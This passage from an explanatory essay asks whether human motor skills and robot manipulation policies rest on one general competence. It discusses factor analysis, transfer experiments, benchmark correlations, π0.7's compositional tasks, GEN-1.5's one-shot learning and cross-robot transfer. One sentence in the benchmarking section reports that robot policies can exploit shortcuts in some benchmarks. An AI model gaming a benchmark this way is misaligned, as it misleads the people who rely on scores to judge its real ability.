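Two factors reproduce these correlations. If each hand task has a loading of 0.8 on a hand ability, and each leg task has a loading of 0.8 on a leg ability, the tasks within each pair correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a hand task and a leg task to correlate at 0.16, the two abilities must correlate at 0.25, since 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16.

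A researcher could simply report two partly separate abilities, or could also explain their correlation of 0.25 with a "second-order" general factor on which each ability has a loading of 0.5. The general factor would then account for (0.8 × 0.5)², or 16 percent, of the variation in each task. Both descriptions fit the table perfectly, so a set of separate abilities like Fleishman's doesn't rule out a general factor above them.

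Fleishman could only find abilities that his tests involved, so his results also depended on the choice of tasks. Researchers also have to name the factors themselves. Hands and colleagues point out that one early researcher classified the vertical jump as a test of leg strength, while another classified it as a test of explosiveness.

### Evidence for a general factor

Later studies often found a general factor, particularly in children. In a 1978 analysis of a widely used test of children's motor skills, one factor accounted for about 70 percent of the variation the items shared. In 2007 Larkin and colleagues analyzed ten varied tasks done by 1,619 ten-year-olds and found a single second-order factor that explained 45 percent of the variance. In 2011 Ibrahim and colleagues tested 330 adolescents on 13 tasks and found one that explained 45.5 percent of the variance for boys and 59.5 percent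 for girls. Hands and colleagues use such results to argue that researchers gave up on general motor ability too soon.

Percentages like these can overstate the evidence for a general ability. Principal component analysis, a common way to extract a first factor, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. In the invented table, this component would explain 49 percent of the variance, although a general ability accounts for only 16 percent and two abilities fit far better than one. How well the one-factor model fits is therefore more informative than the percentage of variance it explains.

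Test designers can also build a general factor into a test by accident. For the 2005 revision of the children's test, the developers kept only items that fit a model with a single dimension, so agreement among the remaining items is poor evidence that movement skills in general have one dimension.

A sample of mixed ages can also produce a general factor unless researchers adjust for age, because older children are better than younger ones at nearly every physical task. This is less of a concern in Larkin and colleagues' study of ten-year-olds. It has also been proposed that motor skills become more specific as people grow up, which could explain why children's results look more general than adults'. *The relationship between motor competence and physical fitness* set out to examine this proposal. However, *Exploration of the Specificity of Motor Skills Hypothesis* compared 12 skills in seven-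 and eight-year-olds and supported Henry's specificity hypothesis.

Motor skills seem to share some common ability, but in adults it is probably a small part of what makes someone good at any particular task.

### A general factor without a general cause

Even a well-established general factor might not correspond to any single thing in the brain or body. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed this for intelligence tests with their mutualism model, in which separate abilities help each other grow. Applied to movement, a child with better balance might get more out of kicking practice, and kicking might in turn improve balance. Each ability $x_i$ changes according to

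$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

$K_i$ is the level the ability would reach by itself, $a_i$ is its growth rate, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Take two abilities that help each other equally, by an amount $m$. Suppose their separate limits, $K_1$ and $K_2$, are unrelated across people and vary equally, so there is no general ability at the start. The correlation between the adult abilities is then

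$$r = \frac{2m}{1 + m^2}$$

If each point of one ability adds an eighth of a point to the other, the correlation is about 0.25, the same as Seashore's average. With eight abilities that all help each other, the same correlation requires only about half as much help between each pair. Factor analysis of these scores would find a general factor, even though the model contains only separate abilities and the links between them.

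This doesn't show that mutual help explains the correlations between motor skills, because shared causes such as general fitness or fast nerves could also produce them. If abilities help each other grow, improving one should eventually improve the others, whereas if a fixed trait causes the correlations, practicing one skill need not help another. *What is Trained Develops! Theoretical Perspective on Skill Learning* reports that two groups of young adults who trained on balance tasks improved only on the tasks they had practiced. But a training study in adults is a weak test of effects that might build up over a whole childhood.

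### What carries over from practice

Experiments on practice test the claim of a single competence more directly than comparisons between people do, because they measure transfer within a person. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that practice in judgments such as estimating the areas of rectangles gave limited help with different shapes and sizes. They proposed that practice transfers only to the extent that two tasks share "identical elements". Their experiments mostly tested perception and judgment, but the idea became influential in research on movement.

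What counts as an element is often unclear. *Teaching Children's Motor Skills for Team Games Through Guided Discovery* lists several candidates, including which limbs a person uses and the relative timing of the movements. If researchers decide which elements two tasks share only after seeing whether practice transferred, the theory can explain any result.

*Structure learning in action* describes an experiment in which people either walked on a treadmill or did a balancing task, wearing either one pair of distorting lenses or a variety of them. They then took a new walking test in which they had to avoid obstacles. Practice with varied lenses helped those who had walked on the treadmill but not those who had balanced. Getting used to changing vision apparently helped only when people had also practiced a similar kind of movement.

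Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, tested whether people can learn what a family of tasks has in common. Participants reached for targets while a cursor showed the position of their hidden hand. In some trials, the cursor moved at an angle to the hand, so a person had to reach in a different direction to hit the target. In general, a linear distortion of this kind has four adjustable numbers:

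$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{cursor}} \\ y_{\text{cursor}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{hand}} \\ y_{\text{hand}} \end{pmatrix}$$

If the distortion is always a rotation, a single angle determines all four numbers. Someone who has learned this only has to find the angle when the next rotation appears. Braun and colleagues call this structural learning.

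One group practiced for 800 trials with rotations between −90 and +90 degrees, and the angle changed at random every eight trials. The rotations averaged about zero, so learning the average would not have helped. A control group practiced without distortion. A third group practiced with as many rotations of about 60 degrees in either direction as the first group, but these were mixed with distortions that also stretched and skewed the movement. This group was there to check whether memory of 60-degree rotations alone could account for any benefit.

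All three groups then faced a fixed rotation of +60 degrees. Over the first ten trials, the group that had practiced random rotations made significantly smaller errors than the controls (p < 0.01). It also did better than the group that had practiced mixed distortions, whose initial aim improved more slowly than the controls'. When the rotation switched to −60 degrees, what people had just learned interfered much less in the random-rotation group than in the other two. In a separate three-dimensional experiment, people who had practiced horizontal rotations adapted faster to new horizontal rotations than to vertical ones.

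Braun and colleagues concluded that the motor system learns the structure of a family of tasks. Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, reproduced the benefit but found a different source for it. Their first experiment divided 40 people into four groups, which differed in whether they practiced on random rotations and whether they were asked to report their aim before each movement. The practice lasted 304 trials and left out angles within 10 degrees of the test angle. People reported their aim by naming a number on a ring around the target. The researchers treated the stated aim as the deliberate part of the correction, and the difference between it and the actual movement as the automatic part.

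Practice again led to faster learning of a 60-degree rotation. Deliberate re-aiming accounted for the entire benefit, and automatic learning contributed little or nothing. In a second experiment, people who had practiced with the cursor traveling too far or not far enough gained no advantage on rotations, so the strategy was not simply a general willingness to aim elsewhere.

Varied practice can therefore help people learn a new task quickly, provided the new task has the same structure. The learners probably carried over a rule about where to aim rather than finer control of the arm. One rotation also differs from another far less than folding shirts differs from climbing stairs.

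### The equivalent test for robots

The robot equivalent of a human test battery would be a table of scores with a row for each policy and a column for each task. Researchers would correlate the columns and compare how well one, two or more factors fit. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) proposes this approach for language models, with the models as the test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) ran such a comparison on 134 AI models and their scores on safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, about as much as in some of the studies of children, but it fit badly. Three factors worked best.

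No published study appears to have done this for robot policies. The closest is a ranking by Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, which covers 44 policies and 212 simulated test cases from four benchmarks. All the tasks involve manipulation. The model behind the ranking gives each policy a general capability $g$ and each test case a difficulty $d$, and predicts the policy's score from the gap between them:

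$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d - g - b)/400}}$$

The adjustment $b$ lets a policy do better or worse on a particular benchmark setting than its general capability suggests. To check the model, the researchers hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its other results. The average error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 when they assumed the policy would match the average of the others.

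Performance on one manipulation benchmark can help predict performance on another. The link was strongest between benchmarks that use the same number of arms. Scores on RoboDojo, a two-armed benchmark, predicted scores on the two-armed RoboTwin 2.0 with an error of 8.3 points, compared with 18.5 from guessing the average score. Scores on the one-armed LIBERO helped predict RoboDojo scores, but they predicted RoboTwin 2.0 scores with an error of 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 from guessing the average.

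The study assumes a single general capability and does not test whether several would fit the data better. One result suggests they might. Language models that controlled the robot without any robot training scored 12 points higher than the study's model predicted on open-ended tasks and 7 points lower on precision tasks. Only three such language models took part, so this result is suggestive at most.

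The policies also date from 2022 to 2026, which causes the same problem as mixing children of different ages. Newer policies are generally better, and release date alone accounts for 55 percent of the variation in general capability. Better training methods and more data could raise scores on every task even if the tasks shared no know-how. Fine-tuning for each benchmark has the opposite effect, weakening the correlation between scores. For example, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained for LIBERO succeeds in 97 percent of LIBERO trials, but OpenVLA-OFT ranks 38th of 44 in general capability. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that policies can exploit shortcuts in some benchmarks, and that LIBERO failed several of their checks.

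*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller but more varied table of results, from real robots. It fine-tuned five policies on 20 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each task. There were five tasks for each of four robots: a cheap single arm, a research-grade arm, a pair of arms and a humanoid. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the policies' rankings on the four robots was 0.24. Four random rankings would score 0.25 on average, so this is no evidence that any policy is better overall. But the tasks differed between robots, so the disagreement may not come from the robots' bodies.

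In a rough calculation from the published success rates, the correlation between tasks averages 0.50 on the same robot and 0.21 on different robots. This covers three robots and leaves out the humanoid, because no policy completed any of its tasks and so its scores don't vary. The pattern resembles the human results, but five policies are far too few for a firm conclusion. Without one of them, π0.5, the average correlation between tasks on different robots falls to −0.14.

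A proper test would need many more policies. Measuring a correlation of 0.25 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 340 independent policies, and existing robot policies are often variations on the same few pretrained models. A laboratory could instead train several hundred small policies with one method, each on a different random selection from a shared collection of manipulation and walking data, and score them all on the same tasks. This would remove the effect of release date and show which training data raised which scores.

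## Combining known skills into new tasks

Comparing scores across many policies would show whether those that are better at one physical skill tend to be better at others. Another way to test for shared skill is to give a robot a task it was never taught and see whether it can combine what it learned from other tasks. Roboticists call this ability compositional generalization, which *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, defines as solving new tasks by systematically recombining known skills, objects and instructions. Language models do this routinely. For example, a model that can translate into French and write JSON, a format for structured data, can produce a French translation in JSON.

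"Combining skills" can refer to achievements of differing difficulty. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) distinguishes joining skills into a sequence from recombining the elements of a task, such as which object goes where. One test in *Riemann-1.0* (2026) mostly involves recombination: the robot already knew the types of object involved, and had to put a particular cube in a bowl or on a plate, following instructions withheld from training. Joining skills is usually harder because each skill has to start from wherever the previous one left the hands and the objects.

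### Four ways to load an air fryer

An air fryer is a small oven with a basket that slides out like a drawer. To load a sweet potato, a robot has to open the basket, pick up the potato, put it in and push the basket shut. The robot could succeed without combining skills it already had. If it had practiced with a black air fryer and was then given a white one, it would be recognizing a new object and repeating a familiar task. If it had practiced with the fryer at the left and right ends of a counter and then used one in the middle, it would be interpolating between two motions it had seen. And if its training data showed a robot loading a carrot into the same fryer, it could retrieve that episode and reproduce the recorded movements with small adjustments.

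Composition requires combining skills learned in different tasks. A robot might have learned to open drawers in an office, pick up potatoes at a sink and put toys in baskets, with no recording of the full sequence at an air fryer. It would also need movements that no recording contains, such as moving from the open basket to the potato without knocking the basket off the counter.

A robot that can combine known steps could perform many more tasks than it was taught. Twenty steps can form 3.2 million different sequences of five. Most make no sense, but the sensible ones are still too many to demonstrate one at a time.

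Until recently, policies that had learned individual skills could rarely combine them into new tasks. *RoboHiMan* (2025) tested policies on 12 tasks that each combine several skills. π0 and its successor π0.5 had moderate success on the four tasks that had been in training, but failed almost completely on the other eight. Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, likewise finds that standard training ties VLAs to particular patterns of behavior, so they fail on new combinations of the same sub-skills. A likely cause is that the training data contains too few combinations of skills, even when it contains many recordings. If every potato in the data goes into a sink, a policy can learn to move the robot to the sink whenever it is holding a potato, regardless of the instruction.

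### How π0.7 works

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, has the same two main parts as π0. The backbone is Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, and the action expert adds another 860 million. The backbone learns to predict the robot's actions as tokens, much as it would predict words. The action expert reads the backbone's internal activity, but its errors do not change the backbone's weights. Ai and colleagues train the two this way because learning from tokens is comparatively stable.

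π0.7 is trained by behavioral cloning, with a prompt alongside the observations. The prompt for the company's earlier models was a short description of the task. The π0.7 prompt can also include the current step, labels for how the recorded attempt went, and pictures of what the scene should look like next.

Text descriptions of individual steps are probably the most important addition for combining skills. Ai and colleagues divided recordings into segments and described each one, so a recording of a robot cleaning a kitchen also provides an example of "open the fridge door". An operator can later ask for that step alone or as part of a new sequence.

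The labels give the length of the recording to the nearest 500 time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. In the experiments, the researchers always asked for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed matching the fastest 15 percent or so of recordings.

The pictures, called subgoal images, show the desired scene a few seconds ahead. A picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to grip it, which an instruction to open the door does not specify. A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator, which the researchers call a world model, makes the pictures. It started as an off-the-shelf model for creating and editing images, and the researchers trained it further on robot recordings, first-person videos of people and other material. It generates a new set whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. Each set takes 1.25 seconds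 on four data-center graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving while it waits.

A subgoal image, which shows the near future, makes the policy's task much easier because the policy only has to infer which movement leads from the present scene to the pictured one. The researchers therefore included these images in only a quarter of the training examples. They also left out other parts of the prompt at random, so the policy can run with or without most of them.

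Up to three networks can work together on a new task. A high-level policy writes the next step, a world model generates an image of the result, and π0.7 moves the arms. A person can also replace the high-level policy by saying each step aloud, which the researchers call coaching.

### New tasks, with and without coaching

Ai and colleagues first tested π0.7 on four kinds of short task for which they had collected no robot data: pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping office items such as headphones and a ruler, and spinning things such as a desk fan. The model could do them from a written instruction, without extra training. It did about as well without subgoal images as with them, so these results can't be due to the image generator.

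The tasks probably differ in how much combining they require. Wiping headphones may be a familiar motion applied to an unfamiliar object. Scooping rice looks more like composition because it has three scored stages: picking up the scoop, filling it and pouring. However, a robot that had scooped coffee beans would already have practiced most of the task. π0.7 also outperformed earlier models on requests such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. Those requests test whether the model can identify the right object, in this case a spoon, and the movement is ordinary.

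Across the experiments, the model's success rate was often above 90 percent on tasks it had trained on. The rate was between 60 and 80 percent on unseen tasks and on known tasks with robots that had never done them, such as folding shirts with a much heavier pair of arms.

Longer tasks were much harder. The researchers tested the robot on loading an air fryer, emptying one, and toasting a bagel, tasks that can take up to five minutes. When they told it to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Ai and colleagues. It did much better when a person coached it through five steps: grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in, and close the fryer. Subgoal images improved its performance further. The two previous models, π0.5 and π0.6, did very badly on these tasks even with coaching, because they generally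 could not follow the instructions.

The scores for these long tasks include partial credit. Loading the air fryer is worth four points, so a robot that did everything except close it would earn three of the four points, or 75 percent.

The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the robot to work without a coach. Each session had recorded what the cameras saw, which steps the person had already given, and which step came next. They fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on these records to write the next instruction itself. On five tasks, including the three long ones, the resulting system did roughly as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to teleoperate the robot. The task was by then no longer new to the system, at least as a sequence of steps, because the copy had learned their order from a person. The movements came from the original training. Bond and Taylor's experiment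 on people had a similar result, with practice improving how people decided where to aim rather than how finely they controlled the arm.

Two further tests make it less likely that π0.7 was just replaying recordings. In the training data, robots clearing a table put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate dish bin. The researchers asked the robot to do the reverse, putting dishes in the trash bin and trash in the dish bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when they had only collected data of food going from the fridge to the microwave. Both tasks combined very familiar movements in a way that went against the training data, so a policy that copied the closest recording would do the wrong thing. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, although it needed subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task.

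### Removing the most varied data

If combining known skills explains the results on unseen tasks, a model should need a wide variety of skills to combine. To check this, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20 percent of the data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20 percent, so both had the same amount of data. They then tested both versions on some of the short unseen tasks.

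The version trained without the most varied data did significantly worse on every task than both the full model and the version with data removed at random. This shows that variety has an effect of its own. The experiment is a better test than the Toyota Research Institute's comparison of pretraining sets, where quantity and variety increased together.

Removing varied data could hurt performance for two reasons. The model may have fewer skills to combine, or it may lose recordings that closely resemble an odd test task, such as wiping headphones. The researchers selected the data by its variety, not by its resemblance to the test tasks, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

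### Scaling up, then showing the robot once

Generalist AI, a company that trains robot models on recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories, has approached new tasks mainly by increasing the amount of such data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of it. The company pretrained versions on different amounts of data, then fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining reduced the error in predicting the next action on all 16. The error $L$ after fine-tuning followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data $D$:

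$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the results. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to benefit. In blind trials on real robots, more pretraining also raised average success rates.

Generalist AI is trying to record every manipulation task people can think of, so a larger dataset also contains more examples close to any given test. This could explain why every kind of task improved together, even without a single competence. Different people collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, which rules out identical recordings but not similar tasks. The formula also has no term for a transfer gap, the error that no amount of pretraining can remove, so it may fit well over the range the company measured but be too optimistic beyond it.

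Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a later model that can pick up a task from a single demonstration. The model takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. A person records the images and movements of a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers, and places the recording in this window. The robot then attempts the task immediately, with objects in new positions and no change to the model's weights. This is in-context learning, which language models also do when given a worked example.

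The average success rate was 59 percent across ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a zipper, unscrewing a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The company then fine-tuned the model for ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, which raised the average to 83 percent. On one held-out task, a single step using one minute of data produced a 66.5 percent success rate. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task.

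Generalist AI did not train the model to learn from prompts and isn't sure why it can. One guess is that the ability comes from repetition in physical work. A worker who packs one box usually packs another, so a model that predicts what comes next may learn to continue the pattern from the previous repetition.

Prompts can also be combined. The company put two demonstrations in the context window, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot performed both tasks in order and added movements that neither recording contained, such as changing its grip between the two. This is composition in the sense of joining skills, although a person chose the skills and their order. The company gives no success rate for this demonstration.

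### Was the skill already there?

Ten steps of fine-tuning changed the weights of GEN-1.5 by less than 0.15 percent. Generalist AI takes this to suggest that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge already in the model, and compares it to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If so, the model learned these skills during pretraining, and the demonstration only indicated which one to use.

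The size of the weight change is weak evidence for this. Let $f$ be the model's error on the new task, $w$ its weights and $\Delta$ a small change to them. Then

$$f(w + \Delta) \approx f(w) + \nabla f(w) \cdot \Delta$$

Training produces a $\Delta$ that points roughly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a network with a billion weights, a random change of the same size would typically have an effect about 30,000 times smaller, because almost all of it would point in directions that don't matter for the task. A change of 0.15 percent can therefore alter behavior a great deal. Ten steps of ordinary size can't move the weights far, whatever the model learns from them.

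The shortness of the demonstrations is more convincing evidence that the robot's skills come from pretraining. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, an article for a Chinese technology outlet, argues that 3 to 12 seconds is too short to teach a robot how to grasp, touch and control objects, and can only show it what to do now. A single recording shows one path from one starting position, so when the robot starts somewhere else, or fumbles and recovers, its corrections have to come from pretraining. Demonstrations made in a simulator also support this conclusion. They worked as prompts for some tasks on the real robot, even though the pretraining data contained no simulation and a simulator is poor at showing how a real zipper resists.

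As pretraining went on, Generalist AI found that it could teach the model new tasks with hundreds of fine-tuning steps, then tens, then one. This suggests that pretraining was supplying more and more of what each task required.

The model probably already had the basic control skills. It is less clear whether it had also learned each task as a whole or assembled it from parts when prompted. Generalist AI says it did not deliberately put the test tasks into the pretraining data, but it also chose them without regard to what that data contained. People often open zippers and jars at home, so the data may well have included many examples. Measuring how often the model succeeds without a demonstration would help, since it might infer the task from seeing a marker beside a cup. Another useful check would be to demonstrate an unusual task with the same marker and cup.

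### Was the air-fryer task new?

The argument that these experiments show general physical skill depends on three premises: the task was new, the robot could already do each part of it, and the model combined those parts. Each premise can be disputed, and most of the public argument has been about whether the task was new.

Physical Intelligence did not deliberately collect demonstrations of loading an air fryer. After a lot of searching, Ai and colleagues found two episodes in their training data in which a robot closed an air fryer in a home. They also found air-fryer recordings from a different robot arm in DROID, an open-source dataset. They describe all of these as "quite different" from what their own robot did in the experiments.

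The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID video, the arm opens the air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is most of the test task except that the test used a sweet potato. The robot's body, the object and the surroundings were still new, but the sequence of opening the drawer and putting something in it was not.

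Retrieval alone doesn't explain the results well. If π0.7 could have replayed the bottle episode with a potato, it should have managed the task when the researchers first asked, but it needed someone to tell it the steps. The episode may still have helped with individual steps, such as pulling out the basket. Retraining the model without the air-fryer episodes would show how much it depended on them, but Ai and colleagues don't report doing this.

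Finding every relevant episode is difficult. One of the two home recordings was labeled "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter", which doesn't mention closing anything. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear in their data under other labels, or incidentally during other tasks. Generalist AI has the same problem. It checked whether one of its tests was new by comparing written descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes, a method that can miss anything the descriptions leave out.

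Ai and colleagues accept that their model may mostly be "remixing" skills and behaviors from other situations. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalization, and that whether a behavior is truly new or recombines old ones, the practical result is the same. A user could ask for a task without first collecting data for it.

The reply is right about the definition, since composition never required the parts to be new, but it doesn't address cases where one recording contains nearly the whole task. Whether a model remixes skills or needs a near match may not matter to someone with a single chore, but it affects what to expect from the next one. A model that remixes should handle many combinations that nobody has recorded, while one that needs a near match will work only when the data contains one, so its developers will have to keep adding recordings.

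### Did the model know the parts and combine them?

What counts as a part depends on how finely one divides the task. Opening an air fryer could be one part or a combination of two, gripping a handle and pulling. If the robot had only ever opened drawers, opening an air fryer would itself be a small generalization. Thorndike's theory of identical elements had the same problem.

Researchers could avoid this by listing the parts beforehand and measuring how often the robot succeeds at each one alone. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and that the steps don't affect each other. The whole task should then succeed with probability

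$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a task has five steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole task should succeed about 77 percent of the time. If the robot matches that rate, combining the steps adds no failures. If it succeeds only 40 percent of the time, combining them does add failures, perhaps because each step leaves objects in positions the next can't handle. A success rate of 60 to 80 percent on unseen tasks could therefore come from small weaknesses in the individual steps just as easily as from difficulty combining them.

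π0.7 also shares the credit for combining skills with the human coach and other parts of the system. In the coached air-fryer trials, a person broke the task into ordered steps. In the later autonomous trials, the high-level policy had learned that order from the coaching. When subgoal images were used, the world model also supplied what each step should look like, drawing on images and videos from the web. π0.7 still had to interpret each instruction, carry it out on an unfamiliar appliance, and begin from wherever the previous step had ended. Prior models couldn't do this, but it is a smaller advance than working out how to use an air fryer. The short tasks are better evidence that π0.7 itself can combine skills, because it did them from one instruction without pictures or coaching.

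A robot can combine skills without having one large network. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) describes a system in which a planning layer breaks a long task into operations that stored skills can carry out. The system can reuse these skills in new tasks without demonstrations of those tasks, and engineers can add a skill without retraining the others. Such a robot could succeed at new combinations even if its skills shared nothing, as in the earlier example of a network with a separate sub-network for every task, provided that something could put the skills in order.

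### From new combinations to general skill

Even a model that combines known skills well can only do tasks made up of those skills. If nothing in its training involves twisting, it can't unscrew a jar by combining pulls and pushes. The one-competence claim also predicts that a model with many skills will need less data to learn a missing one. Results on unseen combinations don't test this prediction, because the model is supposed to know the component skills already. GEN-1.5's results with five minutes of data come closer to testing it, but only if the pretraining data lacked the skills being learned.

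In practice, developers still rely on data from the task itself. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that gives other companies access to its latest models. The company says its general models greatly reduce the data and effort needed for a new task, but customers still upload their own data and fine-tune a model on it before using the model on their robots.

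## Carrying a skill to a different body

Companies that fine-tune a general model for their own robots may have robots with arms unlike any in its training data. Roboticists call the differences between robot bodies, such as shape, weight and sensors, the embodiment gap. A different body is a harder test of shared know-how than a new task for the same arms. A skill should fail on a different body if the policy stores it as a series of joint movements, but it may still work if the policy stores it as effects on objects, such as a sleeve lying flat across the front of a shirt, and can find movements that produce those effects with the new body.

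A simple arm shows why copying joint movements fails. Suppose the arm moves in a flat plane and has two segments of length $\ell$, with the shoulder at angle $q_1$ and the elbow bent by $q_2$. The gripper is then at

$$x = \ell\cos q_1 + \ell\cos(q_1+q_2), \qquad y = \ell\sin q_1 + \ell\sin(q_1+q_2)$$

An arm with 30-centimeter segments, a shoulder angle of 30 degrees and an elbow angle of 60 degrees holds its gripper 52 centimeters from the shoulder. An arm with 45-centimeter segments at the same angles overshoots that point by 26 centimeters. To reach it, the longer arm needs a shoulder angle of about 5 degrees and an elbow angle of about 109 degrees.

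Engineers can calculate those angles, so a policy that outputs gripper positions avoids this problem. Other differences are harder to correct by calculation. A longer arm may hit the table, a heavier one takes longer to stop, and fingers of a different shape may have to approach cloth from a different direction. In such cases even the gripper's path has to change, and only the effect on the object stays the same.

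In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration made a well-known early attempt to share data across bodies, pooling recordings from 22 robots and training policies called RT-X on them. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) credit this kind of pooling with consistent gains, but point out that it is hard to tell whether policies learned movements from the other robots or just became better at handling unfamiliar scenery.

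### Folding shirts with heavier arms

π0.7 provides a more demanding example. Ai and colleagues had recorded most of their laundry folding on lightweight pairs of arms, and none on their pair of UR5e arms, an industrial model that is much longer and heavier. The UR5e arms also stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

π0.7 could still fold shirts with the UR5e arms. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, and completed 85.6 percent of the task on average, counting partial progress. For comparison, the researchers asked ten people to fold shirts by teleoperating the same arms. These people had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, which put them in the top 2 percent of the company's operators, but they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and completed 90.9 percent of the task.

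The match is less exact than it looks. The operators' 80 percent success rate comes from 30 attempts, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 61 to 92 percent. Nobody practiced beforehand, but each person had three attempts, so two-thirds of the attempts were not first tries. Ai and colleagues found the UR5e arms hard to teleoperate and poorly suited to precise grasps. People folding shirts with their own hands would have done far better.

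In the folding data, operators using the lightweight arms often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. When π0.7 controlled the UR5e arms, it grasped the fabric from straight above, which suits the way those arms move. It therefore can't have been replaying joint angles from the data, or even the gripper's path. It more likely transferred the order of the folds and how the cloth should look after each one.

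The vertical grasp may have come from other tasks. π0.7's training data included UR5e arms putting a bag in a backpack and organizing Tupperware. The model could have learned the grasp from these recordings, then used it in a folding sequence learned with the lighter arms. This would still be transfer between bodies, but it would be closer to combining known skills than to discovering a new way to grasp. Checking how often the UR5e recordings contain vertical grasps would help settle the question.

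The 80 percent success rate is also for the version of π0.7 that received generated subgoal images. The model could fold shirts without these images, but it did significantly better with them. Ai and colleagues think the image generator can show suitable grasps and cloth shapes for the new arms, so the generator may have done part of the translation between bodies.

On simpler tasks, results depended on how different the robots were. All three of the company's recent models did well at setting a table, for which several kinds of robot had supplied data. When all the data for a task came from the UR5e arms and the test used the smaller arms, π0.5 did badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. The widest gap was in putting a shirt in a bag, where the data came from a pair of small arms and the test used a single UR5e arm. π0.7 did much better than the other two models. The small robot had held the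 bag open with one arm and inserted the shirt with the other, so the single arm needed a different method. Its longer reach let it place the shirt in the bag from above.

Ai and colleagues compared commands for gripper positions with commands for joint angles in π0.5 and π0.6 and found no substantial difference, although the geometry of the two-segment arm gives some reason to expect gripper positions to transfer better. They used joint angles in the cross-robot tests of π0.7, so the network itself had to compute the right angles for each pair of arms.

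### Learning from people's hands

A human hand differs from a two-fingered gripper more than one robot arm differs from another. But if robots could learn directly from people's hands, they could draw on far more experience than teleoperators can record.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could learn things that only people had demonstrated. Data collectors recorded a total of 14 hours of household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked their hands and converted each hand's movement into the kind of command that moves a gripper. The researchers did not estimate how open each hand was, so the policy had to learn when to open and close its gripper from robot data.

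They fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. In each of four tests, something appeared only in the human recordings:

| Test | Shown only by people | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
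| Packing eggs into two cartons | Sorting the eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

Placing eggs at random would get about half of them right, so the policy without human data was barely sorting. Kareer and colleagues say performance nearly doubled overall. The average score in the table rises by a factor of about 1.6, but their score for the egg test counts correctly placed eggs rather than sorting accuracy.

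Human data helped only when the policy had already been pretrained on enough varied robot data. The researchers repeated the tests with policies pretrained on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the combinations of scene and task in their data for the target robots. A sixth policy was also pretrained on data from other robots. They fine-tuned one copy of each policy with human data and one without, then compared their performance. Human data gave no benefit at 0 or 25 percent and a large benefit at 75 and 100 percent. Pretraining on other robots increased the benefit. On the dresser test, human data may have hurt performance at the lower levels.

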